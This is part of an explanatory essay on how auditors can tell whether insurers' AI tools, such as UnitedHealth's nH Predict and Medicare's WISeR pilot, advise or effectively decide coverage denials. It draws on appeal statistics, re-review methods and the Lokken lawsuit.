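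Suppose one adjuster, Hale, denies 60% of the claims that the software recommends denying, and another, Brandt, denies 99%. A policyholder's chance of being paid then depends heavily on who handles the claim. Brandt may be relying more on the software, or may just be stricter than Hale. The auditor can check by comparing their denial rates on claims that came with no recommendation. If those rates are the same, Brandt is probably giving the software more weight.

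Random assignment can also help researchers judge whether overrides are any good. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. This resembles firm B in the earlier example. Dyevre describes a study of 62 judges in which those who beat the algorithm seemed better at picking out the relevant facts from additional information. An insurer with a few such reviewers could give them the cases on which the software is least reliable.

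An auditor can combine this method with a threshold by measuring the jump separately for each reviewer. Stevenson and Doleac did so to identify the judges who responded most to Virginia's score. They found no evidence that the score had widened racial disparities in sentencing statewide, but the disparities grew among the most responsive judges. An insurer's average could hide a similar effect in one claims office.

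### From courts to claims

No insurer seems to have published a threshold, outage or version comparison of its reviewers' decisions, so evidence from other fields has to serve as a guide, though it doesn't supply a typical figure. Removing one option from ICE's software halved releases, while a randomized trial of a risk score for bail had little overall effect on judges' decisions, according to *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026). The same paper cites fieldwork in a police department and a criminal court where algorithmic tools tended to move discretion to less visible places. If an auditor finds no jump in decisions at a fraud threshold, the next step is to examine the people who enter the facts used to calculate the score.

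Most of these studies also concern forecasts, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that research on distrust of algorithms has mostly used forecasts, while research on automation bias has mostly used tasks with a checkable answer, such as a diagnosis. Some insurance questions are forecasts, such as how long someone will stay in a nursing home, but whether a pipe burst or leaked is closer to a diagnosis. Adjusters may therefore follow software on questions like the pipe's failure more readily than judges follow a risk score.

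## Appeals and independent re-review

Comparisons within live data can show that a recommendation changed decisions, but not whether those decisions were right. To judge that, critics of insurers usually look at the overturn rate, which is the share of appealed denials that the insurer or a later reviewer reverses. A high rate suggests that the insurer refuses care it should cover.

Whether denials were wrong is a separate question from whether the AI made them. If an insurer's software were always right and its physicians always followed it, the software would decide every case even though no appeal would deserve to succeed. An insurer that used no AI could still have a very high overturn rate if its physicians were careless. To connect reversals to an AI, an auditor has to find out what it recommended in each case. Plaintiffs attribute a 90% error rate to nH Predict, but that figure comes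 from reversals on appeal, which don't establish this connection.

### Skilled nursing requests in June 2024

The best recent figures come from *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), by the Office of Inspector General at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG). It covers requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities that 19 Medicare Advantage companies processed in June 2024. The companies denied 12% of these requests, with individual rates from 0.4% to 23%. Patients and their providers appealed 18% of the denials, and the companies reversed 95% of the appealed denials. HHS OIG concluded that companies had initially refused some patients medically necessary care, and it was concerned about the denials that nobody appealed.

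The contractor naviHealth handled half of all the requests and denied 14% of those it handled, compared with 11% where companies reviewed requests themselves and 9% at other contractors. When patients appealed naviHealth's denials, the companies overturned 97%. Companies and contractors denied 40% of nursing home residents' requests for skilled nursing care, compared with 11% of everyone else's.

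According to Healthcare Dive, UnitedHealth, which owns naviHealth, received 42% of the appeals and overturned the denial in 99.7% of them. The overall average was 95%, which means the other companies must have overturned about 92%, so UnitedHealth's high rate was not unusual.

nH Predict may not be the cause of naviHealth's reversals. It estimates how long a patient will need care, so it bears most directly on when coverage ends, while the study covers admissions. Stricter reviewers or a different mix of patients could also explain naviHealth's higher denial rate. HHS OIG raised the possibility that companies don't train and oversee their contractors properly.

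### How many denials could be wrong

The 95% figure applies only to the denials that people appealed. Out of 100 denials, people appealed 18, and about 17 of those were reversed. Nobody tested the other 82, which could be nearly all correct or nearly all wrong.

If a is the share of denials appealed and o is the overturn rate, the share of denials known to have been overturned is a × o. If everyone had appealed, the share overturned would be at most 1 − a(1 − o), which assumes that every unappealed denial would have been overturned. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) gives the rates for two costlier kinds of facility, which HHS OIG covered in a companion report.

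| Facility | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appeals overturned | Denials known to be reversed | Highest possible share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% | 99% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation facility | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% | 82% |
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% | 77% |

The overturn rate for skilled nursing is more than twice that of the other two, but its share of denials known to be reversed is only about four percentage points higher.

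Narrowing these ranges requires an assumption about people who don't appeal. If a tenth of the untested skilled nursing denials were wrong, about 25% of all skilled nursing denials would be wrong. If half were wrong, the figure would be 58%. Hospital staff may appeal only their strongest cases, which would make the untested denials more likely to be correct than the tested ones. But a confused patient with no family nearby may have an equally strong case and never appeal.

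### Why insurers reverse their own denials

Even the 17% isn't a firm minimum, because an insurer can reverse a denial that was correct at the time. AHIP, the health insurers' trade association, made this argument in its reply to HHS OIG. According to *Health plans challenge OIG's MA post-acute findings* in Becker's, AHIP said that providers often add information that was missing at first, and that some denials have administrative causes, such as a facility outside the insurer's network or a service the plan excludes.

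Missing information plausibly explains some overturned denials. If a hospital forgets to send a therapist's assessment and includes it with the appeal, the denial and the reversal may both be correct. An auditor can check for this by comparing the date of each document with the date of the denial. Administrative causes explain the overturn rate less convincingly, since a facility rarely joins a network between a denial and an appeal.

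KFF suggests a more strategic reason. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its denial, the case goes to an independent reviewer, and losing there hurts the plan's star rating, Medicare's public measure of quality. An insurer that expects few appeals might therefore deny freely and reverse any denial that is appealed. Some of the denials it reversed could have been correct.

Connole quotes a proposal that insurers explain each reversal, so that regulators can tell which denials were wrong from the start and which were reversed because of a billing code error or a change in the patient's condition. The explanation would be more useful if it also recorded any AI recommendation and whether the appeal reviewer had seen it.

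Snowbeck (2026) reported in *Report finds high denial rates at UnitedHealth, two other Medicare Advantage plans* that UnitedHealth did not comment on the study. In the nH Predict lawsuit, however, the company says that medical directors make coverage decisions and AI does not. CVS told Becker's that it reviews requests promptly and offers a clear appeals process. The Better Medicare Alliance (2026), a group that promotes Medicare Advantage, objected that the data were from 2024 and said insurers had since dropped about 6.5 million prior authorizations. That change may have spared many patients a review, but it doesn't explain the reversals in 2024.

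HHS OIG recommended that CMS regularly collect data on each request, including the type of service and any contractor involved. It also asked CMS to fix problems in the first reviews of skilled nursing requests, and to find out why denial rates vary between companies and contractors and why nursing home residents face so many denials. CMS neither agreed nor disagreed with the recommendations on skilled nursing. Better data would help, but a record that naviHealth handled a request doesn't show what any software recommended.

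### A random sample of denials

HHS OIG had tested accuracy more directly in an earlier review. It drew a stratified random sample of 250 prior authorization denials and 250 payment denials that 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers had issued in the first week of June 2019, according to Policy & Medicine. After it removed ineligible cases, 247 prior authorization denials and 183 payment denials remained. Coding experts read every file, and physicians examined the medical records in some of them.

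They found that 13% of the prior authorization denials met Medicare's coverage rules, so the insurer should have approved them. ThinkAdvisor's *Medicare Advantage Plans Hit Back at Report on Coverage Denials* (2022) gives the count as 33 out of 247. For a simple random sample, the Wilson formula used earlier for seeded cases would give a 95% interval of about 10% to 18%. The stratified design changes this somewhat, but the interval would still be far narrower than the range of 17% to 99% from appeals.

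A random sample can do this because the investigators chose the cases, so each denial's chance of selection was known and did not depend on whether the patient objected. With appeals, patients and providers choose the cases. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Appeal Outcomes and Audit Findings Raise Concerns* (2018) reports that insurers overturned 75% of appealed denials. Using that rate as the share of all denials that were wrong would give a far higher figure than the random sample's 13%, although the two studies cover different periods and the 75% includes payment denials.

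The 13% figure can't replace the estimate for skilled nursing, because it covers many kinds of treatment and an earlier year. AHIP responded in 2022 that insurers had approved 95% of prior authorization requests in 2018. If 13% of the remaining 5% were wrongly denied, wrong denials were about 0.65% of all requests. That rate fairly describes the system as a whole, but a patient who is denied needs to know how often denials are wrong.

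HHS OIG (2022) found that some insurers wrongly denied requests because they applied clinical criteria that Medicare's rules don't contain. Others said a request lacked documentation when the records already in the file were sufficient, which weakens AHIP's later explanation for reversals. Of the payment requests that insurers denied, 18% met the rules. Most of these errors came from people processing claims manually, so a wrong denial isn't good evidence that an algorithm made the mistake.

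HHS OIG plans to examine a sample of files from post-acute requests, according to TechTarget's *Top Medicare Advantage plans deny up to 80% of rehab requests*. The review could show how many unappealed denials were wrong. It would show the AI's role in those denials only if the investigators also obtained the software's outputs.

### Re-reviewing cases without seeing the AI's answer

An auditor inside an insurer can answer both questions by having outside experts re-decide a random sample of cases and comparing their decisions with the log.

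The auditor should draw the sample from all recommendations to deny, including those that reviewers overrode. A sample of only final denials would omit the errors that reviewers caught. The auditor should also include some requests that the AI recommended approving, because experts who know that every file came with a recommendation to deny are no longer blind to the AI's output.

The auditor gives each expert the original records as they stood on the day of the decision, without the recommendation, any AI summary, the first reviewer's decision or the denial letter. The experts apply the law and the policy's terms, not the insurer's internal guidelines, because experts who used the guidelines would repeat any mistake the guidelines share with the software. In November 2026, UnitedHealth published a review of how its insurance unit writes its coverage criteria. The review found few faults,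 but *UnitedHealth audit of insurer policies ducks question of denials* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026) pointed out that it did not examine how the company applies those criteria to patients.

Two experts read each file separately. Suppose they agree on 90% of the files, and each would refuse 85% of the requests and approve 15%. They would agree on many files by chance, so the auditor calculates Cohen's kappa:

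κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In this example, both experts would approve 10% of the requests, and only one would approve another 10%. Chance agreement is 0.85² + 0.15², or 74.5%, so κ is about 0.61, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. A third expert can settle the split cases, but the auditor should still report how many there were, because a reviewer who followed the AI on one of them didn't clearly make a mistake.

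Once the experts have recorded their answers, the auditor gives them any documents that arrived later. If an expert would refuse a request on the original file but approve it with the new documents, the reversal had an innocent explanation, unless the insurer should have asked for those documents before refusing.

The auditor then joins the results to the log. Here is an invented result for 500 recommendations to deny.

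| Experts' answer on the original file | Reviewer denied | Reviewer approved |
|---|---|---|
| The insurer should deny | 430 | 10 |
| The insurer should approve | 45 | 15 |

The software was wrong 60 times, and reviewers corrected 15 of these errors, a catch rate of 25%. A re-review of the 475 denials alone would have found the 45 uncorrected errors, but not the 15 that reviewers caught. As with seeded cases, the auditor needs a comparison group of reviewers who see no recommendations to estimate how many of the 45 errors were due to the AI.

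This method would also work for the kitchen claim, with the plumber's report in the file and the photograph software's answer removed. No comparable public re-review of life, car or home insurance decisions seems to exist.

Requests for aggregate data are unlikely to produce such a table. In July 2026, two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) asked UnitedHealthcare for yearly numbers of denials, appeals and reversals in post-acute care. They asked separately which AI technologies the company used. Complete answers to both questions could still omit what the software had recommended in the reversed cases.

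### Approvals in Medicare's WISeR pilot

The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model is Medicare's pilot of AI-assisted prior authorization. In Texas, about 62% of requests under the pilot were approved at first, and the share rose to 84% after physicians reviewed the rest, according to Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* (2026). Physicians therefore approved about 58% of the requests they reviewed.

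According to Mondaq, the Electronic Frontier Foundation attributes the initial refusals to the AI in its lawsuit. If that is right, physicians departed from the software more often than they followed it, which would be good evidence that it was advisory. But the software may only have failed to approve those requests without recommending denial, as with the blurred fax in the earlier routing example. Staff may also have made some of the initial decisions. The figures don't show whether physicians would have approved some of the remaining 16 if the software had never assessed them.

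The other states' figures are no easier to interpret. EFF (2026) published records showing that two vendors denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. One of them, Virtix, reviews requests in Washington State and denied more than it approved. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) reported that CMS told Virtix in March that its "denial patterns" raised questions about whether it was following the program's guidance. Ohio's vendor, Innovaccer, had told CMS before the launch that it would approve every request automatically until its software was ready. A gap between the two states' approval rates could therefore reflect Innovaccer's software delays.

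Resubmissions also distort approval rates, since providers can resubmit a refused request as often as they like. Suppose a vendor approves requests for 60 of 100 patients, and then for 30 of the other 40 when their doctors try again. It has approved 64% of the 140 requests but has approved care for 90% of the patients. Exemptions will also distort later rates. Virtix Health's *July WISeR Updates* (2026) announced that providers with an average approval rate of at least 80% had been exempt since June. Without their requests, the vendor's approval rate could fall even if its software and clinicians behaved exactly as before.

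CMS pays vendors for a refusal only if no resubmission or appeal overturns it. This gives vendors a reason to avoid refusals that providers will contest, but not those that providers will accept. CMS also audits vendors' decisions and lowers a vendor's quality score for inaccurate ones, but according to EFF, a low score reduces payment by only 5–10%. If CMS drew its audit cases at random and linked them to the AI's outputs, it would have most of what a blind re-review needs.

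The pilot has also reduced the care patients receive. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) describes a study by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett that compared the six states with the rest of the country. In the first six months, epidural steroid injections fell by 15.0% and the other targeted services by 19.5%. Neprash said they could not yet tell whether the lost care was wasteful or necessary. Reviewing denials again would answer only part of that question, because some doctors may have stopped requesting these treatments, and their patients have no denial to appeal.

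## The dispute over UnitedHealth's nH Predict

*Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group* is the fullest public test so far of whether an insurer's software advises or decides. The lawsuit involves staff targets, review dates, denial rates and reversals on appeal. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, fractured a leg and ankle in 2022. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* reports that UnitedHealth's Medicare Advantage plan paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped, and that Lokken's family paid for nearly a year of further care until he died. His estate sued in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023, and other patients and their families are also plaintiffs. They say an algorithm, nH Predict, ended the coverage, while UnitedHealth says physicians did.

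nH Predict compares a patient with a database of about six million others. It estimates how long the patient will stay in a skilled nursing facility, how much function the patient will regain, how intensive the therapy will be, what help the patient will need afterwards and how likely a return to the hospital is. It also shows where similar patients went when they left. None of these outputs is a denial, but the estimated stay is a recommendation about when coverage might end.

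### What the plan documents promised

In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the patients' claims because the federal Medicare Act overrides them. The claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith implied in contracts survived. Tunheim reasoned that a court could decide these by checking whether UnitedHealth had followed its own plan documents. In those documents, UnitedHealth told members that "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" would make decisions about their care based on whether it was appropriate and covered.

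UnitedHealth reads this as a promise about who decides, which it would keep if a physician made every denial. The patients can point to the words about the basis for decisions. A physician who ends coverage because a predicted date has arrived has not judged whether the care is still appropriate.

The patients' main theory of damages is that they overpaid for their insurance. In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (Riebel, Asp, Morbey and colleagues, 2026), their lawyers argue that members paid premiums for a review process they did not receive. On that theory, the patients could win without proving that any particular denial was medically wrong.

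### UnitedHealth's account

UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (February 2026) gives the company's fullest description of how it makes coverage decisions. Its subsidiary naviHealth employs about 1,500 care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists and other licensed professionals, to follow patients through their stays. A coordinator may extend coverage, but only a medical director may end it. Coordinators who can't establish that a patient still needs the care refer the case to one of about 122 medical directors, all physicians. The company says these directors apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict.

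The company does acknowledge that nH Predict bears on coverage in one way, by helping coordinators decide when to review whether a patient still needs care. It says the coordinators have the final say, based on their clinical judgment, and that Medicare requires nursing facilities to assess patients periodically anyway. Patients would therefore face reviews even without the software, but not necessarily on the same days.

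Much of this account comes from sworn declarations by two naviHealth managers. The declarations are good evidence of how the company designed the process, but they include no figures on how often medical directors let a patient stay past the predicted date.

One of the managers, Allysia Druga, also disclosed that from 2019 until May 2023, a reviewer who referred a request for admission to a medical director had to run an nH Predict report as part of the referral. Druga doesn't say whether the director saw the report. If directors did see it, the company's statement that they never relied on it would be hard to verify from the files, because a director can read a prediction and leave it out of the written reasons. The 2023 change also helps the company, because if naviHealth ran no such reports afterwards, nH Predict can't have directly caused the June 2024 admission denials described earlier.

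### The patients' account

In *Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (Riebel, Asp, Morbey and colleagues, 2026), the patients' lawyers allege that nH Predict's outputs were recommendations in name only. They say naviHealth judged coordinators on how closely they kept to the predictions, and disciplined or dismissed those who deviated. UnitedHealth Group denied this again in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (September 2026).

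The most specific support for the allegation comes from the health news site STAT, which obtained internal naviHealth documents. The documents set a 2023 target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the predicted days. HEALTH CARE un-covered adds that staff who missed the target risked discipline.

One percent of a 14-day prediction is a little over three hours, so the target makes little sense for a single patient, but it could apply to a coordinator's whole caseload. If 50 patients each had a predicted stay of 14 days, the total would be 700 days, and the target would allow a deviation of seven days. One patient who needed ten extra days would exceed that, and the coordinator would have a reason to get other patients out sooner.

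STAT also reported the case of Frances Walter, an 85-year-old in Wisconsin with a shattered shoulder, whose insurer was Security Health Plan, not UnitedHealth. The algorithm estimated that she would be ready to leave the nursing home in 16.6 days, and the insurer stopped paying on day 17. A judge later ruled in her favor. A physician may have followed the prediction, or someone may have scheduled a review for the predicted day and a physician may then have made an independent mistake.

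The patients in the lawsuit who entered a nursing facility lost coverage after about 8 to 19 days. Their lawyers call the stories "remarkably similar", but the day counts mean little unless they can be compared with nH Predict's estimates. Frank Perry's case could be informative because, according to the complaint, UnitedHealth ended coverage for four separate admissions, after about 19, 10, 12 and 14 days. If nH Predict's estimates were close to all four, the match would be unlikely to be a coincidence, but it still wouldn't show whether the physicians had followed the predictions.

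### The "90% error rate"

The lawsuit's best-known claim is that nH Predict has a 90% error rate, which is the share of appealed denials that were reversed. The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. If that means 0.2% of denials, then out of every 10,000 denials, patients appealed 20 and won 18. Because nobody appealed the other 9,980, the formula used earlier for appeals gives a wide range: the share of all denials that would have been reversed on appeal could be anything from 0.18% to 99.98%.

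Even a perfect count of wrong denials would not measure the software's errors, which are the differences between the stay nH Predict predicts and the stay the patient needs. Suppose it predicts 14 days, the patient needs 15, and the insurer ends coverage on day 14 and later reverses the denial. The prediction was only a day off, but the denial counts in full towards the 90%.

### The evidence the court ordered

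UnitedHealth wanted to limit the first stage of evidence-gathering to whether it used nH Predict in place of physicians to deny nursing care to the patients named in the lawsuit. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins, who handles disputes over evidence in the case, refused to divide the evidence-gathering that way. On March 9, 2026, Elkins ordered the company to hand over much of what it had withheld. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) lists records that an auditor might also request.

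| Subject | What UnitedHealth must provide | What Elkins refused |
|---|---|---|
| Policies and training | How naviHealth reviews nursing facility care and trains its staff, from January 2017 | Policies for other kinds of facility; documents on compliance with accepted medical standards |
| The software | Its design goals, expected benefits and use, and the names of its developers | Source code, data, rules and the medical guidelines behind it |
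| Money | Records on buying naviHealth to handle post-acute claims, and the savings projected for those claims | The value, revenue and profits of UnitedHealth's businesses |
| Investigations | Government inquiries into its use of AI on post-acute claims | Internal investigations |
| Staff incentives | Performance reviews, pay and discipline of coordinators and medical directors, from November 2017 | Disciplinary records of all naviHealth employees |
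| Oversight | The AI Review Board's records on nH Predict, and its members' names | Nothing |
| Witnesses | The staff involved in ending coverage for 300 patients, and everyone who trained staff to use nH Predict | The names of everyone involved in such decisions, who number in the thousands |

UnitedHealth objected to providing anything from before July 2019, when naviHealth started working for it and nH Predict came into use for its members. Elkins held that the earlier records matter because comparing them with later ones could show whether staff training, incentives and denials changed once the software was in use.

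Being refused the source code does little harm to the patients' case on the main question, because code can't show what a coordinator or physician did with a prediction. The design goals are more useful because they could show whether the developers meant the software to replace physicians' judgment.

Two of the other refusals matter more. The first covered internal investigations, which might contain the company's own tests of whether staff departed from the predictions. The second covered rehabilitation hospitals and long-term care hospitals, which Elkins excluded because naviHealth doesn't use nH Predict there. That is a sensible legal reason, but an auditor would want those records because facilities without the software provide a comparison group.

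In the dispute over the AI Review Board, according to Riebel and colleagues, UnitedHealth first responded that it had no "Responsible AI Board", then later acknowledged that the body existed under another name. An auditor should therefore ask for the records of whoever oversees the software, whatever title the company gives that person or group.

### How a review date can change the outcome

The two sides argue mainly about whether physicians follow nH Predict. But the timing of reviews can matter even if every physician ignores its predictions.

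Suppose a patient needs 24 days in a nursing facility, and the insurer reviews the case on the predicted day of discharge and every three days after that. Each review goes to a careful physician who never sees the prediction but wrongly ends coverage 10% of the time. With k reviews, the chance that the patient loses coverage too early is 1 − 0.9ᵏ. If the software predicts 20 days, the patient faces two reviews, on days 20 and 23, and the chance is 19%. If it predicts 14 days, the patient faces four reviews, and the chance is 34%. The physicians are equally independent in both cases, so an experiment that hid the prediction from them but left the schedule unchanged would show no effect.

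A target for coordinators would add to this. Imagine 100 patients who have reached their predicted day. Without a target, coordinators extend coverage for 70 and refer 30 to physicians, who end coverage for 18. With a target, coordinators refer 60. The extra 30 patients need care more than the first 30, so physicians end coverage for only nine of them. Denials rise from 18 to 27, although the physicians apply the same standard in both cases.

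Medicare covers a nursing facility only while the patient needs daily skilled care, so UnitedHealth could reasonably answer that some of those nine patients may no longer have qualified, and that coordinators may previously have been too generous. An insurer also has to choose review dates somehow, and a prediction based on similar patients may be better than reviewing everyone on day 10. An earlier review isn't wrong in itself, but it harms patients when physicians make mistakes or when the coordinator's file leaves out evidence that the patient still needs care.

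The company told the court that coordinators' performance measures were irrelevant because coordinators can't deny care. It was willing to show that medical directors' pay did not depend on how many requests they denied. That evidence would support the directors' independence, but it would not cover the coordinators' work, where the alleged target applied. Elkins ordered the company to produce the coordinators' records as well.

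If the allegations about targets are true, nH Predict could determine when a patient's coverage comes under threat but have only an advisory role, or none, in a physician's decision to end it. UnitedHealth could then win on the contract claim, because coordinators are clinical staff and physicians made the denials, even though the software had shortened patients' coverage. The good-faith claim might cover such a scheme, but the company argues that trying to increase profits isn't bad faith.

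### Data that would separate the two accounts

For each stay, an auditor would need the predicted length, every review date and who set it, the coordinator's choice to extend or refer, the medical director's decision, the patient's condition that day, and whether the director could see the prediction. Counting the denials near the predicted day wouldn't be enough. UnitedHealth accepts that the prediction helps set review dates, so we would expect denials to cluster around that day under both accounts.

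To test whether the prediction influences the medical directors, the auditor can compare patients in similar condition whose cases reached a director on day 14, some with a prediction of 14 days and others with a prediction of 20. If directors end coverage for half of each group, the prediction probably isn't influencing them. If they end it for 70% of the first group and 40% of the second, the prediction may be influencing them. The gap might also come from medical differences that the prediction reflects but the auditor didn't measure, so independent physicians should re-review both groups without seeing the predictions.

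To test the coordinators, an auditor needs their running totals against the target. Suppose the same coordinators refer 25% of patients on the predicted day in months when their caseload is within the target, and 40% in months when it is over. One patient's long stay is no reason to doubt that another needs care, so if the patients are otherwise similar, the target is the most likely explanation for the extra referrals. If the referral rates were the same, that would count against the patients' account.

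If nH Predict reports had been leading directors to refuse admission to nursing facilities, denials should have fallen after naviHealth stopped running the reports in May 2023, relative to denials for rehabilitation hospitals, where it never used the software. But STAT's first investigation had appeared two months earlier, and the publicity could have made reviewers more lenient about nursing facilities in particular.

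An insurer could measure the effect of timing directly by postponing the first review by three days for a random half of its patients. Nobody would lose coverage sooner than under the current schedule. Independent physicians could then judge how many of the extra covered days patients had needed.

UnitedHealth Group says it offered records for a statistically valid random sample of the patients the lawsuit seeks to represent, and that the plaintiffs never responded. Elkins ordered the names of staff who handled 300 patients' cases but did not specify how to choose the patients. The plaintiffs' lawyers will be able to use those names to find witnesses, but a random sample of complete files, including the predictions, would better show how often staff departed from the predictions.

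### The case in December 2026

InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial docs* reports that UnitedHealth got a month beyond Elkins's original deadline to produce the documents, after explaining that some of the records went back nearly nine years.

The next major step is class certification, in which Tunheim will decide whether the plaintiffs may represent everyone whose benefits UnitedHealth allegedly denied because of nH Predict since November 2019. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), Elkins set a deadline of December 31, 2026 for the plaintiffs' motion and told both sides to be ready for trial by about December 6, 2027. These dates may since have changed. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026), Elkins gave the plaintiffs' experts until October 14 and asked both sides to propose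 other new deadlines.

At the same hearing, on September 1, Elkins allowed UnitedHealth to add a defense under the filed-rate doctrine, which can bar damages that would in effect replace a price a regulator has approved. Riebel and colleagues had objected that the defense would require them to find out what UnitedHealth told Medicare's regulators about nH Predict and what the regulators reviewed. An auditor could also use those answers to compare how the company described the software to regulators with the instructions it gave coordinators.

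The court has not yet decided which account of nH Predict is right. Humana also used naviHealth and faces a similar class action in federal court in western Kentucky, *Barrows v. Humana* (listed in Georgetown Litigation Tracker's *Award damages to plaintiffs*). If both insurers have to disclose their predictions, review dates and staff targets, an auditor could compare how the same software affected patients under different management.
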